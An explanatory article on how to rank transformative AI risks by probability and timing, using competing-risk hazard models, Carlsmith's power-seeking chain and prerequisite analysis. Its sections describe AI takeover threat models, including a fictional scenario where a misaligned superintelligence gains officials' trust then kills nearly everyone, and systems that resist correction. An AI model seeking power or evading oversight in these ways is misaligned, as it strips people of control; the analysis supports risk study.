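# How to compare and order transformative AI risks by likelihood and timing

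## What is being compared, and why the order matters

Transformative AI is AI whose effects on society are comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Nobody knows what those effects will be. AI systems might escape human control. Criminals or armies might use AI to mount attacks they could not carry out before. A small group might use it to take lasting power, employers might stop needing most human workers, and people might learn and make decisions in quite different ways. Several of these could happen, some sooner than others. Comparing them means asking how likely each one is, when it would come, and how much good or harm it would do. These are separate questions, and people often mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

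The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving. Holden Karnofsky defined it there in 2016 as a more inclusive concept than the older ideas of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and "superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond the best human minds. The definition depends on an AI's effect on the world, so a system that lacks many human abilities can still qualify. The required effect is very large, and a product with a billion users can still fall far short of it. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* (2019), reported that most people who come across the definition misunderstand it.

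The comparison with the Industrial Revolution has since spread well beyond that funder. Nearly 1,800 people, including 16 Nobel laureates, backed a joint statement that AI could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and in far less time (Forbes, 2026). The statement gives a ten-year period in which AI may become "radically more powerful", but no probability.

### The main terms

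Agentic AI pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions with little human direction. An agent might write files, use websites and hand parts of the job to other agents. Automated AI R&D means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, and an intelligence explosion is the very fast progress that results when AI improves AI. Automated research could happen without an explosion, for instance if experiments needed more chips than anyone had. *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional scenario from 2025, depicts an intelligence explosion. In the scenario, an AI that outdoes the best human programmers makes AI research go 4 times faster, one that outdoes the best human researchers makes it go 25 times faster, and superintelligence makes it go 2,000 times faster. AI goes from expert level to superintelligence in less than a year.

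The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with guidance from over 100 experts, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Its glossary uses the slightly different wording "no clear path to regaining control", which could include a loss that lasts only a month. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions across the literature and found disagreement about how capable the AI must be and whether people could ever recover control. They propose three degrees. "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. A forecaster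 could sensibly give the bounded kind a high probability and the strict kind a tiny one. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report* covers both, so readers can infer little about severity from a single probability for "loss of control".

### The candidates

Forethought's article *The first type of transformative AI?* (Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Sourbut, 2025) gives the fullest list of possible first changes. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

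| Kind of change | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Economic | Faster growth and greater wealth; advanced robots in factories and homes; new resource bottlenecks, such as a shortage or glut of energy; teams of people and AI that outperform people alone in many industries |
| Scientific | Faster medical research; a jump in technological research generally; automated AI R&D that leads to an intelligence explosion |
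| Epistemic (how people know things and decide) | Strategic foresight as routine as a weather forecast; personalised misinformation on a large scale, or a defence against it; new ways of coordinating to make decisions |
| Power and influence | Mass unemployment and wider inequality; far more centralised control of armies; stronger democracy through wider participation and better oversight; shifts of power among states and companies; wide access to dangerous knowledge or cheap weapons |
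| Roughly existential | AI systems that may deserve moral consideration; brain emulation that strains ideas of personhood; takeover by misaligned agents, meaning agents whose goals conflict with what people intended |

The list shows how much can happen before anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, but it gives no probabilities or dates. An early transformation is any large AI-driven change that comes before superintelligence or instead of it. The order matters because early changes affect how later ones go, by altering who holds power, what people think about AI and what tools they have.

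A transformation is any large change, so many of the entries are or could be beneficial. Widely used forecasting tools might keep governments out of wars, but they might also mislead everyone at once. A ranking that includes only dangers would leave out developments such as better foresight or faster medical progress, which could come first and change how the dangers play out.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes four uses of the word "risk": an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its cost. It illustrates the last with a chatbot that has a 1% chance of giving wrong medical advice, at an average cost of $500,000 in liability, for an expected cost of $5,000 per consultation. But a 50% chance of losing $10,000 also has an expected cost of $5,000. The product alone doesn't distinguish a rare, severe harm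 from a frequent, smaller one, or show when either might happen.

### Defining the events before ranking them

The categories overlap, so their probabilities can't simply be added. For example, using an AI system to help make a biological weapon is both misuse by a person and a case of an AI system having a dangerous capability. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that it plausibly belongs under both headings. The ranking also depends on how finely the categories are divided. In an invented example, a forecaster gives AI-assisted attacks a 12% chance and a takeover by AI agents 8%. If the attacks are split into cyberattacks at 7% and biological attacks at 6%, with a 1% chance of both, takeover moves to the top of the list even though the forecaster's beliefs haven't changed.

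Size also matters for timing because, as Forethought points out, small transformations tend to come before big ones. Almost any forecast will put "AI costs some people their jobs" before "AI agents take over the world", but we can't infer from this whether upheaval at work on the scale of the industrial revolution comes before takeover. A fair comparison needs a threshold for each event, such as a stated share of the workforce out of work for a stated time, and the thresholds need to mark changes of roughly similar size.

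### Losses with no obvious moment

Some dangers are hard to date because they develop gradually. Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's prospects. The decisive hypothesis is that the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system turning on people. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller harms (manipulation, insecurity, lost trust, economic disruption) build up and interact until society has so little resilience left that a fairly modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. In that case, the date of the collapse would be a poor guide to when the trouble began.

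Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower loss that may not need a final shock. They argue that economies and states serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because these systems can't run without human labour and thought. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. If AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for human work, firms that keep people in charge lose to firms that don't, and money stops flowing mainly to workers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens. None of this requires a power-seeking AI system or a sudden jump in ability.

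The end state could differ considerably depending on how far disempowerment goes. In "relative" disempowerment, people stay wealthy, perhaps through a basic income, and measured economic growth is strong, but people's share of economic influence shrinks towards zero. In "absolute" disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich.

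Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts leave out resistance. Their feedback loops only make things worse, whereas historically societies have fought over new technologies, and conflict can make a path branch or reverse. This is a good reason to doubt that the slide would be smooth. The objection is somewhat less fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't notice the slide and stop it. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to shape law and opinion in favour of automation. Neither side gives a numerical estimate of how likely that pressure is to outweigh public hostility. On order, Jedlička adds that people may react so strongly to the expectation of advanced AI that the biggest disruption comes before the AI arrives.

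Definitions of loss of control often exclude gradual loss, which is a problem for forecasts. Bengio and colleagues separate active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that they gradually lose control. Their discussion covers the active kind. Stix and colleagues also leave out human disempowerment. A low probability of loss of control under either definition would therefore not show that gradual disempowerment is unlikely.

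### Three dates for each danger

"When will it happen?" can mean when a danger becomes possible, when the damage occurs, or when people can no longer change the outcome (the point of no return).

Harm may come long after AI becomes capable of causing it, so a forecast that AI will be capable of something terrible by 2028 is not a forecast that it will happen that year. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough ability, access and permissions to cause loss of control once something triggers it, such as a misaligned goal or an ordinary malfunction. Society could remain in that state for years, and they advise preparing to prevent a trigger indefinitely.

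Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover Is Not the Day the AI Takes Over* (2020), argues that the date that matters for planning is the point of no return. People ask when advanced AI will arrive so they can decide what to do, such as whether to start a plan that will take many years to produce results. Such a plan is useful only if the results come while they can still change something, and that chance could disappear well before any AI holds visible power. In one of his cases, a developer still has a superhuman agent confined, but nobody knows how to make such systems safe, rivals are about to build their own, and there is no time to persuade them to stop. Conquest might still be years away. In another, AI is weak at everything except persuasion, and persuasion tools have made public debate so partisan that no government will take the danger seriously. In this second case, an epistemic transformation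 causes the point of no return for a takeover before a takeover is technically possible.

*AI 2027* describes a fictional scenario in which a superintelligent system with its own goals has become a trusted adviser to American officials by December 2027. In the scenario, that is probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. The system kills nearly everyone in mid-2030. During the two and a half years in between, the economy booms, most diseases become curable, and the United States and China agree to end an arms race, so anyone watching for visible harm would have felt safer every year. The dates are no evidence about when any of this would occur, but they show how a plan aimed at 2030 could be more than two years too late.

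With other dangers, the damage comes before any point of no return. For years after mass unemployment begins to cause harm, voters could still respond with taxes, benefits or limits on automation. The point of no return, if there is one, comes when people no longer have enough leverage to insist on such measures.

The point of no return depends on who is acting and what they can do. A government able to shut down data centres has a later one than a charity that can only publish research. Kokotajlo defines it relative to people working to reduce AI risk, and he allows that their influence might decline over several years, or may already have begun to. In that case no single date is quite right, and it makes more sense to estimate how much influence is left each year.

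### The same events in two orders

Take two events from the list. In one, AI systems automate AI research and an intelligence explosion follows. In the other, AI tools for forecasting and negotiation become so good that governments and companies routinely rely on them. (Both orders are simplified from trajectories that Forethought sketches.)

If the explosion comes first, superintelligence arrives in a world with much the same institutions as today's and no better ways to understand what is happening. For that case, Forethought suggests preparing now to hand safety research over to AI systems, and perhaps preparing for a coordinated slowdown. If the tools come first, decision-makers may understand their situation far better by the time AI research takes off, and agreements that look hopeless today may become feasible. It then makes sense to work now on measuring which tools deserve trust,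 and to draft plans that assume much more ambitious cooperation. For example, spending next year building a test for whether forecasting assistants mislead their users is a good choice if the tools come first, but if the explosion does, hardly anyone will have relied on those assistants before the decisions that mattered.

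## Probability when one event can prevent or change another

A forecaster who gives loss of control a 25% chance over the next ten years may mean "25% if nothing else on the list happens first". But a group that seized power first could shut down the AI projects that would have escaped control, and a war could destroy the factories that make AI chips. Adding up or ranking the separate probabilities leaves out these effects.

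Medical statisticians have the same problem, because a patient who dies of a heart attack can't later die of cancer. They call such events "competing risks", and their methods also apply to events that happen to a whole society.

### Hazards and first events

The hazard rate of an event is the chance per unit of time that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. When several events compete, the condition is that none of them has happened yet. Schmeller, Erdmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenge of Time‐to‐Event Analysis for Multiple Events*, a guide for medical researchers, derive the other quantities from the hazards. Each kind of event has its own hazard, and the sum of them is the hazard of anything happening at all. That sum determines survival, S(t), the probability that nothing has happened by time t:

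S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ [h₁(u) + h₂(u) + h₃(u)] du)

With a constant total hazard of 3% a year, survival after three years is e^(−0.09), or 91.4%.

The cumulative incidence of an event is the probability that it is the first of the competing events to occur by a given date. For event k it is:

Fₖ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ hₖ(u) S(u) du

Event k comes first at moment u if none of the events has happened before u, which has probability S(u), and k then happens, which has probability hₖ(u) du. The integral adds up the product of these two probabilities over every moment until t. Since S depends on all the hazards, a higher hazard for one event lowers the cumulative incidence of the others, even if their own hazards stay the same.

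Allignol, Schumacher and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding competing risks*, suggest picturing this as two random draws. The first uses the combined hazards to set when the first event occurs, and the second picks which event it is, with probabilities proportional to the hazards at that time. They prefer this to a common alternative in which every event has its own hidden date and only the earliest occurs. Hidden dates lead to strange questions, such as whether a patient who has died of heart disease would still die of something else later. It is just as strange to forecast when mass unemployment would occur in a world where AI has already killed everyone.

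### An invented example

Suppose the yearly hazards of three dangers are as follows. The numbers are invented, and for now the first event ends the story.

| Event | Years 1 to 3 | Years 4 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-casualty attack using AI | 2% | 2% |
| Seizure of power using AI | 0.5% | 2% |
| Loss of control | 0.5% | 4% |

The attack needs only people who want to carry it out and AI that is good enough to help them, so its hazard is steady. The other two need more capable AI, and their hazards jump after year 3. (A steady hazard is typical of a state risk, which grows with the time spent in a dangerous condition.) The formula gives these probabilities, rounded to one decimal place:

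| Outcome | After 3 years | After 10 years | After 10 years with no attack hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack comes first | 5.7% | 15.5% | 0% |
| Seizure of power comes first | 1.4% | 11.2% | 12.6% |
| Loss of control comes first | 1.4% | 21.0% | 23.7% |
| None of them | 91.4% | 52.2% | 63.8% |

Which event is most likely to come first depends on the period considered. Over three years, the attack is four times as likely to come first as either of the others, but over ten years, loss of control is the most likely to come first.

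Loss of control has twice the attack's hazard from the start of year 4. But the attack's cumulative incidence is already higher by then, so loss of control doesn't overtake it until about 5.6 years in. That earlier difference is irrelevant to someone who reaches the end of year 3 with none of the events having happened. For that person, the chances over the remaining seven years are 21.4% for loss of control and 10.7% for each of the others.

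The last column of the table shows what happens if a perfect defence removes the attack hazard. The attack came first in 15.5% of cases, but removing it raises "none" by only 11.6 points. In the rest of those cases, one of the other events happens later in the ten years instead, which adds 2.6 points to loss of control and 1.3 to the seizure of power.

The 11.6 can also be calculated directly. With no competing events, the attack would have an 18.1% chance of happening over ten years. The chance that neither of the other events happens is 63.8%. Preventing the attack changes whether the world avoids all three events only if the attack would have happened and neither of the others would. Multiplying the two chances gives 11.6%.

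Loss of control has become more probable here, although its hazard is still 4% a year in the later period. Gorfine and Nevo (2026), in *Censoring, Competing Events, and Multistate Models*, describe the same effect in medicine, where a treatment can raise the risk of one event solely by lowering the risk of another. So a forecaster's probability for loss of control can rise after a biosecurity breakthrough even if the breakthrough didn't make AI any less safe.

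This matters more when the risks are larger. In *existential risk modelling with continuous time markov*, Ismam applied the method to the estimates of existential risk over a century in philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Ord put the risk from nuclear war at 0.1%. Eliminating it lowers the total risk by 0.082 percentage points, which is close enough to 0.1 for most purposes. In an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, Adam considered two risks, one with a 90% chance of survival and the other with 99%. Reducing the larger risk by a small amount improves overall survival about 10% more than reducing the smaller one by the same amount. If the larger risk has only an 80% chance of survival, the advantage is about 24%. Simply adding the probabilities is accurate enough for rare catastrophes, but not for several AI-driven changes that each have a good chance of happening this decade.

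### How the danger was removed

Few real policies set one hazard to zero and leave the others unchanged, though assuming so makes the calculation easier. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* gives the example of a heavy smoker who died of lung cancer at 54. How much longer he would have lived without the cancer depends on how he avoided it. If he had never smoked, he might have gained many years, because his risks of heart disease and other cancers would also have been lower. Chemotherapy that cured him would have left those risks unchanged, so he might have gained few.

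The same is true of an AI-assisted biological attack. Stockpiles of vaccines and protective equipment would reduce the harm from an attack but do little about the other two dangers. Restricting the most capable AI systems to a few vetted users might prevent the attack, but it would also give those users an advantage over everyone else, which could raise the hazard of a seizure of power. Slowing AI development overall might lower all three hazards. A forecaster asked what happens "if there is no attack" needs to know which of these measures to assume. Gorfine and Nevo go further and argue that imagining away a competing event is often impossible or scientifically uninformative.

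### Hazards that nobody knows

The example also assumed that the hazards were known. A commenter on Ismam's article pointed out that Ord's probabilities include uncertainty about the underlying rates, and that a model that ignores this uncertainty will overestimate how quickly risk builds up.

For example, suppose a forecaster thinks the hazard of some event is either 1% or 9% a year, with equal probability. This forecaster should give the event a 34% chance of happening within ten years, which is the average of the ten-year probabilities under the two rates. A constant hazard of 5%, the average of the two rates, would give 39%. That is too high because the longer nothing happens, the more likely it is that the low rate is the true one. After ten years without the event, the forecaster should give the 9% rate a probability of only 31%, and the expected hazard falls from 5% to about 3.5%.

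This applies only if the hazard is constant. Ten years without an incident before AI could do something dangerous give little evidence about the hazard once it can.

### When people survive the first event

Treating the first event as the end makes sense for the "strict", permanent kind of loss of control, but much less for an attack. A country that loses thousands of people to an AI-assisted attack survives, and someone may still seize power in it.

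A multi-state model can represent events that prevent or change one another. It consists of a list of states the world can be in and a hazard for each possible move between them. Schmeller and colleagues use one for a trial in which 1,022 heart-failure patients returned to hospital 3,016 times, as many as 27 times for a single patient, and 663 died. An analysis of first events alone would ignore everything that happened to patients after their first return, including many of the deaths.

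The invented example can be changed so that an attack moves the world into a new state, "after an attack", in which a seizure of power or loss of control can still happen and still ends the sequence. If the attack changes neither hazard, the ten-year chances are 23.7% for loss of control and 12.6% for a seizure. These are the same as with no attack hazard, because the attack no longer prevents either event.

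Now suppose that the government responds to the attack by taking emergency powers, which doubles the hazard of a seizure of power, and by passing strict rules on AI, which halves the hazard of loss of control. If the attack comes at the end of year 3, a seizure of power has a 22.9% chance over the next seven years and loss of control has an 11.4% chance. Without these policy changes, a seizure of power would have an 11.4% chance and loss of control a 22.9% chance.

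As of the start of year 1, the difference is much smaller. Loss of control is still more likely, at 22.3% against 13.9% for the seizure of power, because in most cases there is no attack, and when there is one it often comes late. So it would be reasonable to put loss of control first in today's plans, and to have another plan ready that puts the seizure of power first if an attack happens.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, thinks it plausible that a survivable disaster would make later ones less likely. Harmful failures that people manage to contain could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, expects people not to act on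 the warning. Governments haven't banned "gain-of-function" research, which can make viruses more dangerous, even though Soares thinks its benefits are dubious and only a handful of academics defend it. AI would presumably be harder to restrict because it has enormous business interests behind it.

Carlsmith found that comparison fairly compelling, but replied that some disasters would be too large to ignore. If an AI system killed 50 million people and stopping it meant turning off the entire internet, he could imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb each other's computing centres. Soares accepted that this might be enough. But he doubts that such a disaster will happen, because the AI would have to be capable of killing 50 million people but not everyone, and he thinks AI is unlikely to stay in that range for long. Carlsmith's argument is about what would follow a disaster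 of that size, while Soares's is about how likely one is. Neither estimated the probability of the disaster or of the response to it.

Multi-state models need a separate hazard for every arrow between states. If the hazards are constant, the probabilities follow from fairly simple formulas, and *Stacked probability plots of the extended illness-death model using constant transition hazards* (Grodd, Weber and Wolkewitz, 2024) provides a free tool that applies them. Constant hazards are often unrealistic, though. Even the more flexible standard models make the "Markov assumption" that the next move depends on the current state and the date, not on how or when the world reached that state. But public alarm fades, so the hazards ten years after an attack probably differ from those ten weeks after it.

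One remedy is to add states, such as "after a second attack". *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* does something similar on a larger scale, with a model in which civilisation can collapse more than once. Hospitals can estimate the extra hazards from thousands of patients, but there are no such data for AI catastrophes, so each added state requires several more guesses.

Asking forecasters "how likely is loss of control if there has been an attack?" can also mislead, because the answer may reflect more than the attack's own effect. Gorfine and Nevo warn that patients who develop a disease during a trial are no longer a random sample of those who entered it. Similarly, a world in which someone has carried out an AI-assisted attack probably had more capable AI, or worse security, beforehand. A forecaster might sensibly give loss of control a higher probability in that world even if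 the attack did nothing to cause it. Preventing the attack would then leave most of the extra risk in place.

### Two dates do not fix an order

Forecasters give dates more often than hazards, but the order of two median dates doesn't show how likely the events are to happen in that order. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone's median is 2032 for event A and 2034 for event B, and that each forecast is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of four years. How likely is A to come first?

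The two forecasts aren't enough to determine how likely A is to come before B, because that also depends on the correlation between the dates, ρ. If the dates are jointly normal, the gap between them is also normal, with a mean of two years and a standard deviation of 4 × √(2(1 − ρ)) years. If the dates are independent, that standard deviation is 5.7 years and A comes first 64% of the time. With a correlation of 0.9, it falls to 1.8 years and A comes first 87% of the time.

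A high correlation is plausible when both events depend on the same thing. If A and B both need AI that can work unsupervised for weeks, a delay in building such AI delays both, and the gap between them hardly changes. A forecaster can have very little idea when either will happen and still be fairly confident about the order. The correlation can also be negative, for example if two projects compete for the same chips. If the dates are jointly normal, a negative correlation changes the chance that A comes first less than a positive one does, and even a correlation of −1 only lowers it to 60%.

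Without the assumption that the dates are jointly normal, the range is much wider. *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (2022) sets out the Makarov bounds, which are the lowest and highest probabilities compatible with two separate forecasts. In this case, the probability that A comes first could be anywhere from about 20% to 100%. It would be 100% if B always came exactly two years after A. The lower bound is possible because the two bell curves overlap by about 80%, and B could come a moment before A in all of those cases. Such a pattern is implausible, but the two separate forecasts don't rule it out. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) applies the same bounds to medical treatments and shows that they can become tighter when researchers calculate them separately for patients with different characteristics and then average them. The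 equivalent for AI would be to ask for both dates under fast progress and again under slow progress.

It would be simpler still to ask forecasters directly which event they expect first, or when they would expect B if A happened in 2030. Forecasters also need a way to answer "never", because a normal distribution puts all its probability on B happening at some date, which can't be right if A might prevent B.

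### Multiplying the steps of one story

One way to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened is to break the scenario into steps, estimate the probability of each step given the earlier ones, and multiply these probabilities. The best-known example for AI is Carlsmith's April 2021 report, which estimates the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070.

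| Step, by 2070 | Probability given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans, understands what power over people would let it do, and outperforms the best humans at tasks such as research or strategy | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build versions that won't seek power in unintended ways than versions that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
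| Some of these systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. The estimate gives the likelihood of a catastrophe by 2070 but doesn't indicate when before then it would come. The last two steps fix the severity.

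The method is useful because it lets people see where they disagree. Someone who is certain that the first step will happen can replace 65% with 100% and get an overall probability of 7.9%. Carlsmith also gave a shorter version with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which makes about 5%. Soares put those steps at 85%, 95% and 95%, which makes 77%. Little of the gap comes from the first step, whether such AI will exist by 2070. The biggest difference is in the last step, whether misaligned systems will disempower humanity once deployed.

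Even so, the later steps depend partly on when the first one happens. Soares would give much better odds of survival if AI of this kind arrived after 2070, because there would be more time to prepare. Anyone who moves the first step forward by decades should probably change the later numbers too. The 7.9% above doesn't include this adjustment.

Soares mainly objects that chains like this tend to produce low numbers whatever the subject. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain give each step something like 50%, which comes to 12.5% over three steps and about 1.5% over six. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspects that it came mostly from this effect. Soares's own estimate also fell, from 77% with three steps to 69% with six.

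Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps is sound if each later probability is conditional on the earlier steps, but people find it hard to imagine fully that those steps have happened. Suppose there are three steps and two equally likely worlds, a safe one where each step independently has a 20% chance and a dangerous one where each has an 80% chance. Each step on its own has a 50% chance overall, so multiplying those figures gives 12.5%, but the correct probability of all three steps happening is 26%. Once the first step has happened, the world is probably the dangerous one, so the second step should get 68% and, if that happens too, the third should get 76%.

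Carlsmith anticipated much of this. He warns in the report that people may not update enough on the earlier steps being true when they estimate later ones, that using more steps tends to lower the final estimate, and that the catastrophe could happen even if some step is false. He would add a percentage point or two for that last possibility. He also tried low and high values for every step and got results from about 1% to about 40%. This range indicates how far the 5% estimate can be relied on.

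In reply to Soares, he argued that some predictions do require many separate things to happen. For example, the probability of being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, just after you win the lottery, should be tiny. If the steps share a common cause, he would make that cause a separate step. In the two-worlds example, this means first estimating the probability of the dangerous world and then multiplying within each world, which gives the correct 26%.

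Soares thinks a better test is to write a chain for the opposite conclusion. In one such chain, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem turns out to be pretty easy, and researchers take it seriously and are competent. Illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which Soares doesn't endorse, give a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith objected that humanity might survive without all three, for instance if a mediocre research community solved an easy problem. That is a fair objection, and it applies equally to his own six steps, because a chain that lists only one route to an outcome, whether disaster or safety, makes that outcome look too unlikely.

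## What has to happen before each danger arrives, and the record to 2026

In the invented example, the hazards of a seizure of power and of loss of control jumped after year 3 because both needed more capable AI. A forecaster of real risks needs a reason to put the jump in one year rather than another. One way to find a reason is to ask what still has to happen before a danger becomes possible, and how long that will take.

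### From five factors to a procedure

Forethought suggests five factors for judging which AI transformation comes first:

- **Technical requirements:** which capabilities the change needs, whether there are shorter paths to it, and which breakthroughs are missing.
- **Attention and investment:** whether people are already working on the technology or will have reason to, and whether social or political opposition might stop them.
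- **Time to transformation:** how quickly people would refine, deploy and adopt the technology once it exists.
- **Comparison:** whether the existence of one technology makes it likely that another already exists or is in use.
- **Deliberate strategic effort:** whether funders, developers or public debate might push one technology ahead of another because of its expected effects.

Comparing the dangers helps forecasters avoid treating their arrival dates as independent. An AI system that can find security flaws in large programs without help can probably also do a good deal of AI research, since both involve long programming tasks. People can also partly choose the order in which the dangers arrive, so a forecast can turn out wrong because people acted on it.

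A forecaster can turn these factors into four steps:

1. List everything that must be in place before the danger can happen.
2. Estimate when the last of these things will arrive.
3. Add the time between that date and serious harm.
4. Work out what defenders can do in that time, and lower the probability or severity of the harm accordingly.

Defence only sometimes changes the date. Masks in storage don't postpone an attack with a virus, but fewer people die in it.

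When a danger has several prerequisites with uncertain dates, the last tends to arrive later than the date forecast for any one of them. Suppose a danger needs three things, and the forecast for each is a normal distribution with a median of 2030 and a standard deviation of three years. If the dates are independent, the chance that all three have arrived by 2030 is 12.5%, and the median date for the last one is about two and a half years later. If all three depend on the same advance and arrive together, the median stays at 2030.

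Alternative routes have the opposite effect. If two independent routes lead to the same harm and each has a 50% chance of being open by 2030, the chance that at least one is open by then is 75%. Forecasters will therefore expect a danger too early if they forget a prerequisite and too late if they forget a route.

### What each danger is waiting for

The table applies the steps to five dangers. The entries are rough judgements about timing, and they don't indicate how likely each danger is.

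| Danger | Slowest prerequisite | Delay before serious harm | What defenders can do in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Access to a capable model, and the computing power to use it on a large scale | Short | Repair flaws first; cut off attackers' access to models |
| Biological attack | Physical materials and laboratory skill | Longer, but hard to observe | Little, unless vaccines and equipment are ready |
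| Seizure of power | Institutional footholds, such as command of automated forces | Possibly very short | Courts, legislatures and officials can resist, if they still have the means |
| Mass job loss | Adoption by employers | Years, with some harm from the start | Taxes, benefits, retraining, incentives to keep staff |
| Loss of control | Capability, misaligned behaviour and opportunity in the same system | Anything from hours to years | Monitor systems, restrict their access, shut them down |

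Cyberattacks have the fewest preconditions left to meet. Many people want to carry them out, the targets are already online, and attackers don't need a laboratory. In early November 2026, OpenAI gave a few vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. The Indian Express reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* that OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. They also used it to help develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI sent Linux's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed fixes.

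About two weeks later, OpenAI put models with comparable abilities on general sale. Many organisations take longer than that to install an available patch. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* advises banks to assume that attackers now have the same tools as defenders. This is slightly overstated, because the public models refuse some dangerous requests, though not reliably. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the new models' safety document, quotes OpenAI's admission that it had to adjust the models after they became worse at resisting attempts to get round their safeguards.

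A biological attack needs materials, equipment and practical skill, none of which a language model can supply by itself. So if AI became equally good at hacking and biology at the same time, the biological danger would probably still arrive later. AI can, however, reduce the need for expert knowledge. OpenAI therefore sets its threshold for extra biological safeguards at the point where a model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm.

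Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have a strong advantage and the catastrophe could be much worse. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, whereas a new drug typically spends seven or eight years in the American or European approval system. Regulators can go much faster in an emergency, but even the first Covid vaccines took most of a year. Much of the useful defence therefore has to exist before the attack.

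Amodei also worries that governments or companies could use AI to seize power. A fully automated drone army might obey unlawful orders that soldiers might refuse. Besides AI able to run such an army, this would require somebody to buy the drones, the state to come to rely on them, and the would-be ruler to command them. These steps are probably the slowest part, because budgets, laws and appointments usually change more slowly than software.

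People already in office could become able to seize power years before outsiders could, because a head of government already commands the armed forces and only has to automate them, while a rebel faction starts with nothing. Amodei thinks a seizure could happen very quickly or in secret, so he wants safeguards in place beforehand. His proposals include making autonomous weapons subject to oversight by courts and legislatures, and having governments ban their domestic use.

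Mass job loss requires AI that is good enough and employers who reorganise work around it. In January 2026 Amodei expected AI to displace half of entry-level knowledge workers within five years. Fortune (2026) reported him saying that the share wouldn't be higher because human-level AI would take a while to spread through society. A year earlier he had predicted that AI would write up to 90% of software code within six to nine months. Fortune found this largely true of Anthropic, which has more reason than most companies to use its own product early.

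A forecaster could go wrong by treating the most advanced firm as typical or by assuming that adoption is always gradual. Forethought notes that uptake can be sudden once a technology reaches a certain quality. Researchers disagree about whether adoption will be slow enough for powerful agents to arrive before wider change. Unlike an attack, job loss may have no single prerequisite that sets it off, because the harm starts with the first employers to adopt the technology.

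Loss of control requires one AI system to meet three conditions at the same time. It must be capable of serious harm and of resisting correction, it must behave in ways people didn't intend, and it must have an opportunity, such as access to important computers without close monitoring. Each condition can exist without the others. A badly behaved chatbot with no access to anything is a nuisance, and a highly capable agent can do useful work for years if it behaves well. But people tend to give more capable systems more access, so the conditions aren't independent and their probabilities can't simply be multiplied.

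### Amodei's order

In the June essay, Amodei ordered three of these dangers by timing. He wrote that frontier models already posed very real cyber risks, citing Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, as his main example. He believed that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI autonomy, including loss of control, might not be far behind.

This statement is about when models become dangerous, not when harm occurs, and it gives no probabilities and no dates more exact than "soon". Amodei discusses job loss and seizures of power at length elsewhere in the essay but doesn't place them in the sequence.

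The order fits the prerequisites reasonably well, since a biological attack needs materials and a cyberattack doesn't. But the gaps between the dangers may be small. In the same essay, Amodei expects AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two if current trends continue. If all three dangers arrive within such a short period, an error of a few months in any date could change their order. Amodei's view is worth taking seriously because he sees test results that outsiders don't, but the company he runs has a commercial interest in how governments respond to it.

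### When the laboratories raised their safeguards

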